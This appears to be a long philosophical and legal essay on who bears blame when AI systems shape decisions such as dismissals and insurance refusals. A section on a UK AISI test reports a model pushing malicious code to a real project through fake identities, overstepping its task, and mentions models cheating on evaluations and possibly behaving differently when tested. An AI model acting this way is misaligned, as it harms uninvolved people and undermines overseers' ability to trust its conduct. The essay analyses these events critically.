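The excuse of following an order works best for someone like a sheriff who evicts a family on a judge's order. In the United States, the family generally can't get damages from the sheriff, even if the judge was wrong, as long as the order looks valid and comes from a court with the power to issue such orders. In *Valdez v. City and County of Denver* (1989), a federal appeals court reasoned that officials shouldn't have to answer for decisions they have no power to control. This protection covers sheriffs only while they do what the judge ordered. In *Martin v. Board of County Commissioners* (1990), the same court ruled that a warrant didn't shield deputies from a claim that they had used too much force when they arrested a woman who was in hospital with a fractured neck.

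Soldiers get much less protection. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission wrote down the principles that judges had applied to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Under Principle IV, acting on a superior's order doesn't relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, leaves a little more room. A defendant can plead superior orders if three conditions all hold:

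1. The defendant had a legal obligation to obey.
2. The defendant didn't know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

Duress is a separate defence, and the person making the threat needn't have any authority. Under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, the threat must be of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, without intending to cause a greater harm than the one threatened. English law is similar. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords required a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing a job isn't nearly enough under either law. The court also refused the defence to anyone who could reasonably have escaped the threat.

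None of these rules settles who deserves blame. Suppose a sheriff realises that the judge mixed up two addresses in an eviction order. He could ring the court, but he dislikes the family at the wrong address and evicts them anyway. He deserves plenty of blame, even though he may be safe from a lawsuit.

### Why an order can excuse

Several things about an ordinary sheriff's position help explain why he normally isn't to blame for carrying out a judge's eviction order. The judge has the authority to command him, and he has a duty to obey. He would face consequences for refusing. Nothing in front of him clearly shows that the eviction is wrong. And the judge has considered the case and will have to answer for the decision if the family appeals.

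An excuse doesn't need all of these. A bank clerk who opens the safe for a gunman has no duty to obey him, but the danger of refusing is enough to excuse the clerk. Authority, by contrast, can make obeying the right thing to do, and someone who did the right thing doesn't need an excuse.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how authority does this. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a soldier called Jeremy whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons not to. Jeremy admits his friend may be right, but says it isn't for him to decide. On Raz's view, an order from a genuine authority replaces at least some of the reasons Jeremy would otherwise have weighed for himself, rather than just adding one more.

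In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that someone normally has this kind of authority over people who will do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they follow that person's directives than if they work things out alone. Two people in a dispute may go to an arbitrator for this reason, and it would be pointless if each then did what they had wanted to do all along. So an authority's directives can be binding even when the directives are mistaken. Raz leaves open whether clear mistakes are an exception, but points out that a clear mistake isn't the same as a large one. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see the mistake, however small it is, while a total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. Article 33 similarly requires a soldier to notice an obvious wrong,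 but not to redo all of his superior's thinking.

Estlund (2007) argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* that a soldier can have a duty to fight in a war that is in fact unjust, if the order comes from a legitimate political process that honestly tried to find out whether the war was just and is reasonably good at doing so. He compares the soldier to a jailer. If a fair trial convicts an innocent man, the jailer should still keep him locked up, even if she thinks the jury got it wrong. A prison system in which each jailer decided for herself who was guilty would be much worse.

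Jeff McMahan rejects this kind of argument in *Killing in War* (2009). He thinks institutions, however well they work, can't make it permissible to kill people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The comparison with the jailer also looks weak here, because the prisoner lives under the courts that convicted him and can appeal, while people in another country have no say in the decision to attack them. But even if Estlund is wrong about killing, he may be right about less serious wrongs. For example, a clerk who sends out a tax demand after a proper hearing hasn't done anything wrong, even if she thinks the amount is slightly too high.

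### Advice from a machine

The table compares the sheriff's position with Ivo's, first if Birch lets him ignore the system and then if Birch makes him follow it.

| | Judge's order | AI output alone | AI output that staff must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to command | The judge's | None | The employer's |
| Duty to obey | Yes | None | Yes, within limits |
| Cost of refusing | Punishment or loss of office | None | A warning or dismissal |
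| Clear signs of wrongdoing | Rarely visible to the sheriff | In the file, if Ivo opens it | In the file, if Ivo opens it |
| Someone above who answers | The judge, who heard the case | Nobody above has judged the case | Whoever made the rule |

Raz's account seems to count against the first row. If caseworkers at the benefits office would make fewer mistakes by following the AI than by deciding for themselves, the AI appears to pass Raz's test, and a caseworker who obeyed it would be in the same position as Jeremy.

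Raz had a reply to this. In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), he held that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. A reliability score isn't such a view. This reply works less well for an agent built on a language model, which can write a paragraph explaining why Maria ought to go. Estlund has a better one in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A brilliant heart surgeon doesn't gain the right to order strangers into hospital just because they would live longer if they obeyed. Likewise, the AI's good record gives caseworkers a reason to trust it without giving it a right to their obedience.

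Trusting good advice can also be an excuse, but it works differently from obeying an order. A nurse who gives a drug because of a blood test isn't to blame if the laboratory made a rare mistake. Her excuse is that she reasonably believed the result, so she loses it once she has good grounds for doubt. Jeremy could still plead the order even if he thought his officer was mistaken. If Ivo had read the hospital letters and concluded that Maria should keep her job, the system's recommendation to the contrary would not excuse him. But he didn't read them, so his excuse depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the system without checking.

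An AI's words can still strongly influence what people do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of one of her residences. The sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime, and Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But the chatbot had encouraged Chail, not ordered him to act, and he went to prison.

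### Making staff follow the system

Suppose Birch now tells its personnel staff that they must release every letter the system generates. Anyone who holds one back gets a formal warning, and anyone who gets a second warning is fired. Ivo can now cite a real order, but both the order and the threat came from the director. The system can't fire Ivo or care whether he obeys.

This gives Ivo a better excuse than he had before, but how much better depends on what he stood to lose and what he could have done without risking it. He deserves less criticism for releasing the letter if losing his job would have left him unable to pay the next month's rent than if he could easily have found another job. Either way, he could have told the director about the hospital treatment or told Maria how to appeal. His excuse also gets weaker if he keeps releasing letters he knows are unjust, month after month.

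The new rule makes the director's position worse. When Ivo was free to hold a letter back, the director could at least say that somebody might catch the system's mistakes, but now anyone who catches one has to send the letter anyway.

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show whether something like this happened at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with six million others in a database. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

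Lokken's estate and other patients are suing over their Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run with public money. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that UnitedHealth set targets for keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, which would be a margin of less than five hours for a 20-day stay. They also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, even when a patient needed more care. Healthcare Dive reports that some of these allegations come from an investigation by the news site Stat, and that UnitedHealth denies using the program to make coverage decisions.

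UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. Only physicians can refuse care, and the company says they do so after reviewing each patient's clinical information and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs care.

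Even if all this is true, the program may affect refusals indirectly, because it helps determine when someone asks whether UnitedHealth should stop paying. But the doctors would have made the decisions and would be answerable for them. UnitedHealth's defence in court is that doctors, not the AI, decided.

If the plaintiffs are right, many of the employees were in Ivo's position under the new rule. A coordinator who feared for her job might have a partial excuse for following a projection she thought was wrong. The managers who set the target couldn't use the same excuse, since they would be the ones who made her follow it.

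The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew that nH Predict had a "90% error rate", a figure that many people have since repeated. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of the refusals that patients challenged were reversed, not on a test of the program, and patients probably challenge the refusals that look most clearly wrong. The complaint also says that about 0.2% of patients appeal, but it cites a report on a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, about 12% of refused requests for advance approval were appealed, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That means insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. That reversal rate would be a serious failing in any system, human or automated, but it doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

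The case is now mainly about a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, and dismissed five others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid because they bought a review by clinicians and got nH Predict. On this theory, customers could have overpaid even if a physician would have made the same decision.

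The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement. This material could show whether staff were really free to disagree with the program. The magistrate judge cited a Senate report that found the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Since the company began using both together, the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed. The judge left for later the question of whether the program made coverage decisions.

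At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The timetable set in May by *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) would have the case ready for trial in about December 2027. As of the September hearing, no court had decided whether the allegations about nH Predict are true.

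### When the person gives the order

The comparison with orders fits Birch better if the director, who made the rule about absences, is the superior and the system is the subordinate. Superior orders is a defense for the person who received the order, so it can't help the person who gave it.

Under an old doctrine, criminal law treats someone who gets another person to commit a crime as the perpetrator if that other person can't be guilty, perhaps because they are a small child or don't know what is going on. Lawyers call the other person an innocent agent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The nurse and the child were innocent,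 but the mother was guilty of murder, even though the baby hadn't died in the way she planned.

Modern criminal codes still hold people responsible for crimes they commit through someone else. Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced many American states, someone who has the state of mind a crime requires and causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out is accountable for that person's conduct. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible.

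An AI isn't legally a person, so a court might not call it an innocent agent. It could reach the same result more simply by treating the AI as a tool, like the poison dispenser on a timer. If the director told an AI agent to forge Maria's attendance record, the director would be responsible for the forgery. Using software might make the crime easier, since machines are more likely than people to carry out dishonest instructions. Whether the court treats the AI as an innocent agent or a tool, the fact that the AI can't be guilty gives the director no defence. The same reasoning applies to blame outside the criminal law. A director who sets up a system to dismiss people for being ill has dismissed them deliberately, even if that isn't a crime.

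Krook considers AI agents that hire people. On the website RentAHuman, agents can already advertise for someone to take a photograph, taste some food or attend a meeting. An agent could also pay one person to collect a parcel and another to deliver it, without either knowing that the contents are stolen. Both people would be innocent agents, and the AI that hired them can't be guilty either. If a user set the AI to work in order to steal the goods, that user is the perpetrator, however many steps lie in between.

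Innocent agency doesn't apply when the AI chooses a means that nobody intended. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Suppose the director tells an agent to cut the cost of sick leave by a tenth within the law, and it sends forged disciplinary warnings to people with long illnesses until some of them resign. The director, who never meant to deceive anyone, shouldn't be treated as having committed fraud through the agent. *R v Michael* is different because the mother wanted the baby to die, even though she didn't expect the way it happened.

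The director may still be guilty of a lesser crime. Some crimes require only recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A director who had read that such agents sometimes forge documents, and who told this one to do whatever it took and not report back, could fairly be called reckless. The director's later conduct also matters. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, civilian superiors can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they consciously ignored information that clearly indicated those crimes and failed to do what they reasonably could to stop them. An AI isn't a criminal subordinate in the legal sense, but a director who finds the forged warnings and leaves the agent running is in much the same position.

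Krook would close the remaining gap by changing the law. He proposes strict liability for users, and for the people whom agents hire, when a risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who deliberately bypass an AI's safeguards. People who bypass safeguards deliberately are good candidates for blame. Strict liability is harder to defend in criminal law, because a conviction usually marks someone publicly as a wrongdoer, and a careful user might have done nothing wrong.

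### When the law gives the order

A legislature can put a whole organisation in the sheriff's position. Suppose a new law requires every warehouse to dismiss anyone who misses eight shifts in a year, for any reason, or lose its licence. Birch dismisses Maria. The legislature had the authority to make the law, Birch has a duty to obey it, and refusing could put everyone there out of work. If Estlund is right about jailers, the director may even be doing the right thing. The lawmakers decided that people should lose their jobs for being ill, so they have to justify the rule and deserve most of the blame if they can't.

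That is less true if the organisation helped to get the law passed. A director who lobbied for it can hardly tell Maria that he has no choice. Nor can a legislature excuse every act. If the law told firms to dismiss everyone of a certain religion, the director should refuse, just as a soldier should refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

More often, a law requires only part of what an organisation does. If it required warehouses to monitor attendance with an approved AI system but didn't specify what to do with the results, the decision to dismiss people would still be Birch's. The director would also be responsible for anything Birch had discretion over, such as how much notice Maria got and whether anyone told her the real reason.

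E-Verify, an American system for checking whether new employees may legally work, compares the details they give with government records. Arizona requires all employers to use it. The records are sometimes wrong, for instance when someone has changed their name after marrying. The government is responsible for those errors, and Arizona's lawmakers are responsible for making employers rely on the system. But the 1996 federal statute that set up E-Verify bars employers from dismissing someone over a mismatch until it is final, which gives the employee a chance to contest it. An employer that dismisses someone at the first mismatch can't blame Congress, because the statute required it to wait.

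## What do owners, developers, deployers and operators each answer for?

The E-Verify statute defines the duties of the government and of employers. Most AI systems come with no such division. After Maria's dismissal, the developer can say that Birch chose to use the software on its staff, the director can say that the developer built it, and both can say that Ivo released the letter.

### Five grounds for holding someone responsible

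People can be held responsible for what a system does on at least five common grounds: they controlled it, they could have foreseen the harm, they could have prevented it, they benefited from the system, or they had accepted a role whose duties covered the matter. At Birch, these grounds apply to different people.

Suppose the system is meant to ignore absences that a supervisor has cleared, which it recognises by a code in the attendance record. The developer's engineers know that the system counts every absence without the code. Birch's supervisors know that they clear most absences by word of mouth and hardly ever enter the code. Nobody knows both facts, so Maria's nine hospital shifts count against her. A family owns Birch and lives on its profits.

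| Ground | Owners | Developer | Director | Ivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Can replace the director | Designed how the system counts absences | Chose to use it for dismissals | Releases or holds each letter |
| Foresight | Very little | Knows that a missing code counts as a bad absence | Could find out how supervisors record absences | Only if he opens the file |
| Power to prevent harm | Through the director | Could warn its customers | Could stop using the system | Could hold Maria's letter |
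| Benefit | The firm's savings | The licence fee | Perhaps a bonus | A shorter afternoon |
| Role accepted in advance | Choosing a competent director | Selling a product fit for its purpose | Treating staff fairly | Checking letters before they go out |

The power to prevent a harm matters to blame when someone also has a duty to use it and some sign that they should. Ivo most clearly had that power, since he could have held the letter back a minute before it went out. A technician could also have prevented the harm by unplugging the server, but he isn't to blame, because he had no reason to suspect anything and no authority to switch off the firm's computers.

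Foresight is harder to apply here because nobody foresaw that missing codes would cost Maria her job, so both firms might plead ignorance. But the developer could have told its customers that the system depends on the code, and the director could have asked how the system identifies excused absences. Their ignorance excuses them only if it was reasonable not to do so, and one phone call would have been enough to raise the issue.

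Benefiting from a decision is a good reason to make someone pay for the harm it does, and a reason to expect more care from them, but it isn't enough to make them blameworthy. If the family saves £60,000 a year because managers no longer read files, it seems fair that the family should pay when somebody loses a job as a result. Otherwise it would keep the savings while its workers bore the losses. But the colleague who takes over Maria's shifts benefits too, and has done nothing wrong. The family deserves blame only if it did something like pressing the director to buy the cheapest system.

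Written descriptions of roles can mislead because people write them in their own favour. The developer's contract might say that the customer is responsible for every decision made with the software. That may settle which firm pays the other, but Maria never signed the contract, so it can't cancel any duty the developer has to her, such as not hiding faults in software it sells for deciding dismissals.

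Now suppose everyone had behaved worse. The developer had heard about the missing codes from other customers and kept quiet, the director had ignored two complaints from supervisors, and Ivo had skipped the files so he could leave early. Each could be fully to blame, as each of the two thieves was for the safe, but they need not be equally to blame. The director is probably more to blame than Ivo. If Maria learns about the director in March and about the developer's silence in June, she then has a second party to be angry with, but no reason to forgive the director unless the director had asked the developer and received a false answer.

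### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson made "the problem of many hands" a standard phrase with *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which he asked whom to blame for a policy that many officials had shaped. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed, what they could have known, and whether anyone had forced them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, or blaming the organisation as a whole, which tends to excuse everyone in it.

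That approach works for Birch, but it requires a lot of information. Dividing up a job can also make everybody a little careless. Suppose three people check the monthly list, and a careful check catches 80% of the wrongful dismissals. If the checks are independent, three careful ones would let through 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each person skims because the other two are also checking, and so catches only 40%, together they let through 0.6³, or about 22%. That is slightly more than the 20% one careful person would miss alone. Each of them can truthfully say that the mistake also had to get past two colleagues. This explains the failure, but it isn't much of an excuse for anyone who knew how the others were checking.

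AI agents can add steps between a person's decision and its effect. One model may draft a plan, another may look up the data, and a third program may act on the result, with no person involved in between. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of such a workflow. This is a plausible account of how responsible people feel, but it needs more support as an account of who deserves blame, because extra steps between the director and Maria don't change what the director knew when setting up the workflow. Those steps could make the harm harder to foresee, which would matter, but a director who builds a process too long for anyone to follow can be blamed for that choice.

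### The person nearest the machine

When it is hard to tell who is responsible for a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, uses the term for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person closest to the failure similarly protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

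One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had made a serious mistake, but somebody else had designed the panel that misled them.

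A person in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's poor safety procedures and its failure to deal with drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. She received nearly all the blame. She probably deserved some, since watching the road was her job, but that doesn't mean she deserved so much.

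Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, who had all used an AI system to support decisions for at least three months. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers found three arrangements. Sometimes the AI assisted a professional, who still decided. Sometimes it acted as a manager, setting a default schedule that workers had to justify departing from. Sometimes it acted as an arbiter, making the decision itself, for instance on a loan, and leaving the worker to explain it. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer."

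Lee, Mutlu and Lee call the mismatch an "accountability-authority asymmetry". It was sharpest in the arbiter arrangement, where workers sometimes could neither explain a refusal nor tell the system about something it had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. The researchers interviewed only sixteen people, chosen as contrasting cases, so the study can't show how common this is. They also didn't interview the managers or customers. But in July 2026, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described in the *Harvard Business Review* a field study over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which also found employers expecting staff to defend decisions that an AI had made. The two studies show who has to face the customer, often someone other than the person who chose the system, but neither measured how much blame the workers deserved.

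Management advice can make the mismatch worse. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed. One of them, the chief executive Amit Shah, said that calling an agent an autonomous decision maker allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The article that presented the results recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system, including its developers and the firm that deploys it, so that they share responsibility. Naming a person is much easier than governing the whole system, so many organisations will probably only name a person.

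Suppose Birch expands to forty warehouses and appoints Ivo as its Accountable Human for Dismissals. The system now produces 400 letters a month, and he has two working days, or 16 hours, to approve them, which leaves 2.4 minutes per letter. If reading a file properly takes twenty minutes, he would need about 133 hours. His new title gives Maria somebody to complain to, but it doesn't give him any more power to save her job, and it could let the director say that a named person reviewed every case.

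The appointment would be fairer if Ivo had enough time to read the files and could stop a single letter or the whole batch without risking punishment. He would then deserve more blame if he approved the letters without checking them. Without those things, most of the blame for an unread file belongs to the person who decided how many files Ivo would get.

### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

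The director might instead volunteer, writing to all the staff before the system goes live: "Whatever this system does, I will answer for it." Under Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" proposal, someone who makes such a promise accepts blame and punishment in advance. Kiener rejects their version in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) and defends a weaker one. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI sometimes leaves a responsibility gap, and argues that people can close it by making themselves answerable, before or after the harm happens.

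He compares this to consent. A patient who agrees to an operation changes what the surgeon may do simply by saying so. Philosophers call an ability of this kind a normative power, and promising is another familiar example. In outline, the argument goes:

1. People can sometimes change what they owe each other simply by communicating that they mean to.
2. Being answerable largely consists in owing other people something, such as an explanation.
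3. So someone who wasn't answerable for a harm can become answerable by taking it on.

This seems right, within limits. The person who takes responsibility needs to be able to find out what happened and do something about it. If a stranger in another country announced that he would answer for everything that went wrong at Birch, Maria would gain nothing, because he couldn't open her file or give her job back. Taking responsibility, like giving consent, also shouldn't count when it is done under threat. If Ivo accepts his new title only to keep his job, he hasn't freely taken on responsibility.

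Promising to answer for the system's mistakes doesn't make every mistake the director's fault. Suppose the system misreads a badly printed hospital letter despite every reasonable precaution. The director owes Maria an explanation, an apology and an effort to put things right, and would have owed her less without the promise, but isn't to blame for the misreading.

Accepting responsibility can lead to blame later, because the promise creates new duties that the person may break. If Maria asks what happened and the director won't reply, the director has broken a promise to her, a separate wrong from the dismissal. If workers stopped keeping copies of their hospital letters because they trusted the director to check, careless checking is worse than it would have been without the promise.

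The promise could also launder blame. When a director says "I take full responsibility," people may stop asking questions, and the director may never have to explain who chose the cheapest product or why nobody tested it. Kiener's proposal avoids this problem only if people take it literally and let Maria ask those questions. If the developer hid a fault, the director's promise doesn't make the developer any less blameworthy.

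### A safety test that reached strangers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models for dangers, ran a test that went wrong in a way that involved nearly all these grounds. AISI had set several models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, developed by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake identities to press the project's volunteer maintainers to accept the code. A human maintainer refused. AISI's August *Incident Report* says its investigations found no resulting real-world harm.

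AISI acted as both deployer and operator. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It misconfigured some tasks, which made them appear to the model to be impossible within the permitted limits. It didn't tell the models to leave outsiders alone. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test, so its general security team noticed a problem only when unusual data left the system. AISI admits that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

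Four days before the behaviour began, AISI published a post saying that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The cheating was a warning that the models wouldn't reliably stay within the rules, which is a good reason to watch them. AISI couldn't have predicted this incident from it, though, because cheating on a test is very different from deceiving strangers.

Outside experts disagreed about how bad this was. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice, though he also raised the lack of purpose-built monitoring. Both can be right, because somebody has to test dangerous models under realistic conditions, and the public benefits when they do. That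 justifies some risk, but not leaving out a precaution that would have been a small burden compared with what could go wrong.

Anthropic's part was to train the model. The set-up alone doesn't explain what happened, because other models behaved differently in the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026, counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. By AISI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models in none of their 44.

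AISI researchers later tested the difference more carefully by putting eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which nothing they did could reach the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and 1% for Opus 5, a newer one. Something about Mythos 5 itself evidently mattered, and its developer is responsible for how it trained the model.

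Anthropic also had some foresight. By June 2026 it had written in Mythos 5's system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks, that the model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. As with Sparrow's programmers, who warned the army about their aircraft, the warning passes some of the responsibility to whoever uses the system after reading it. But it also proves that Anthropic knew of the risk. How much blame Anthropic deserves depends largely on whether it could have trained the model better at the time, and on what it knew about AISI's precautions.

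On the first point, Anthropic owes an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but say they know too little about that training to be confident. Anthropic's early public comments were mostly about the test. In August, it said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Later that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the internet access was deliberate and announced an in-depth analysis. By October it was addressing the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

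That phrase sounds like blame for the model. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In a person, that might be an honest mistake. So Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

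Telling Mythos 5 that a real person would suffer made no measurable difference to whether it attacked, but forbidding the attack usually stopped it. Something that obeys a prohibition but ignores the moral reason behind it is a poor candidate for moral agency, at least during this kind of task. Anthropic can reasonably call the conduct dishonest, since the word describes a pattern of behaviour that its engineers need to fix, but using the word doesn't reduce what Anthropic or AISI has to answer for.

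AISI could have prevented the incident by restricting the internet access or watching the test, and Anthropic perhaps by training the model differently. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which amounts to accepting that it can't use the model's behaviour as an excuse. The case for blaming AISI over the monitoring is fairly strong, because it controlled the test and could have monitored it. The case against Anthropic is harder to judge from outside. Its later models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that those models behaved well because they recognised a test.

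The people who stopped the malicious code had no part in the test and had never agreed to one. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code examined it safely, and the maintainer rejected it. If they had been less careful, AISI and Anthropic would have had far more to apologise for, even though their own conduct would have been just as careful or careless as it was.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

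AISI and Anthropic published their accounts within three months, but Dutch parents whom the tax authority had wrongly treated as fraudsters waited years for an explanation. From about 2005 to 2019, the authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each, and some lost their homes. The official inquiries give the software a smaller part in the scandal than people often suggest when they describe it as one about an algorithm.

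The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and its staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. In a 2020 investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who had to judge these applications got no information about why they had scored so highly.

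People decided what happened after the check. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a mother who had received €9,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to return the full €9,000. They also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare, without evidence against each family. In those cases the risk model often played no part in who came under suspicion.

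The model helped to determine who came under suspicion, and the officials' rule determined how much they lost. If the tax authority had picked files at random, applicants without Dutch nationality would have faced no extra checks, but the rule would still have ruined anyone who couldn't find a receipt. If the authority had kept the model but asked only for the money that parents couldn't account for, the discrimination would have continued, but most families could have paid.

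*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a report by a Dutch parliamentary committee, criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed a harsh law and demanded toughness after an earlier fraud case. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), also found failures in all three branches of the state. This is the problem of many hands on a national scale, and each institution could say that another had approved its actions.

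Ministers answered first. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won an election, and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law protects the state from prosecution for its official tasks. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, a fine that one part of the state paid to another. The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000.

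Dutch ministers accept in advance that they will answer to parliament for everything their departments do, including things they never heard about. Their resignations therefore resemble the director's promise to Birch's staff, and don't show which of them deserved blame. The evidence against some officials is more specific. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly in one of the group cases and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families in the same case. The managers who set Palmen's advice aside knew far more than most of the ministers who later resigned, and could have started paying the parents back two years before the Council of State changed its position.

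## Do people blame a person less when an AI made the decision?

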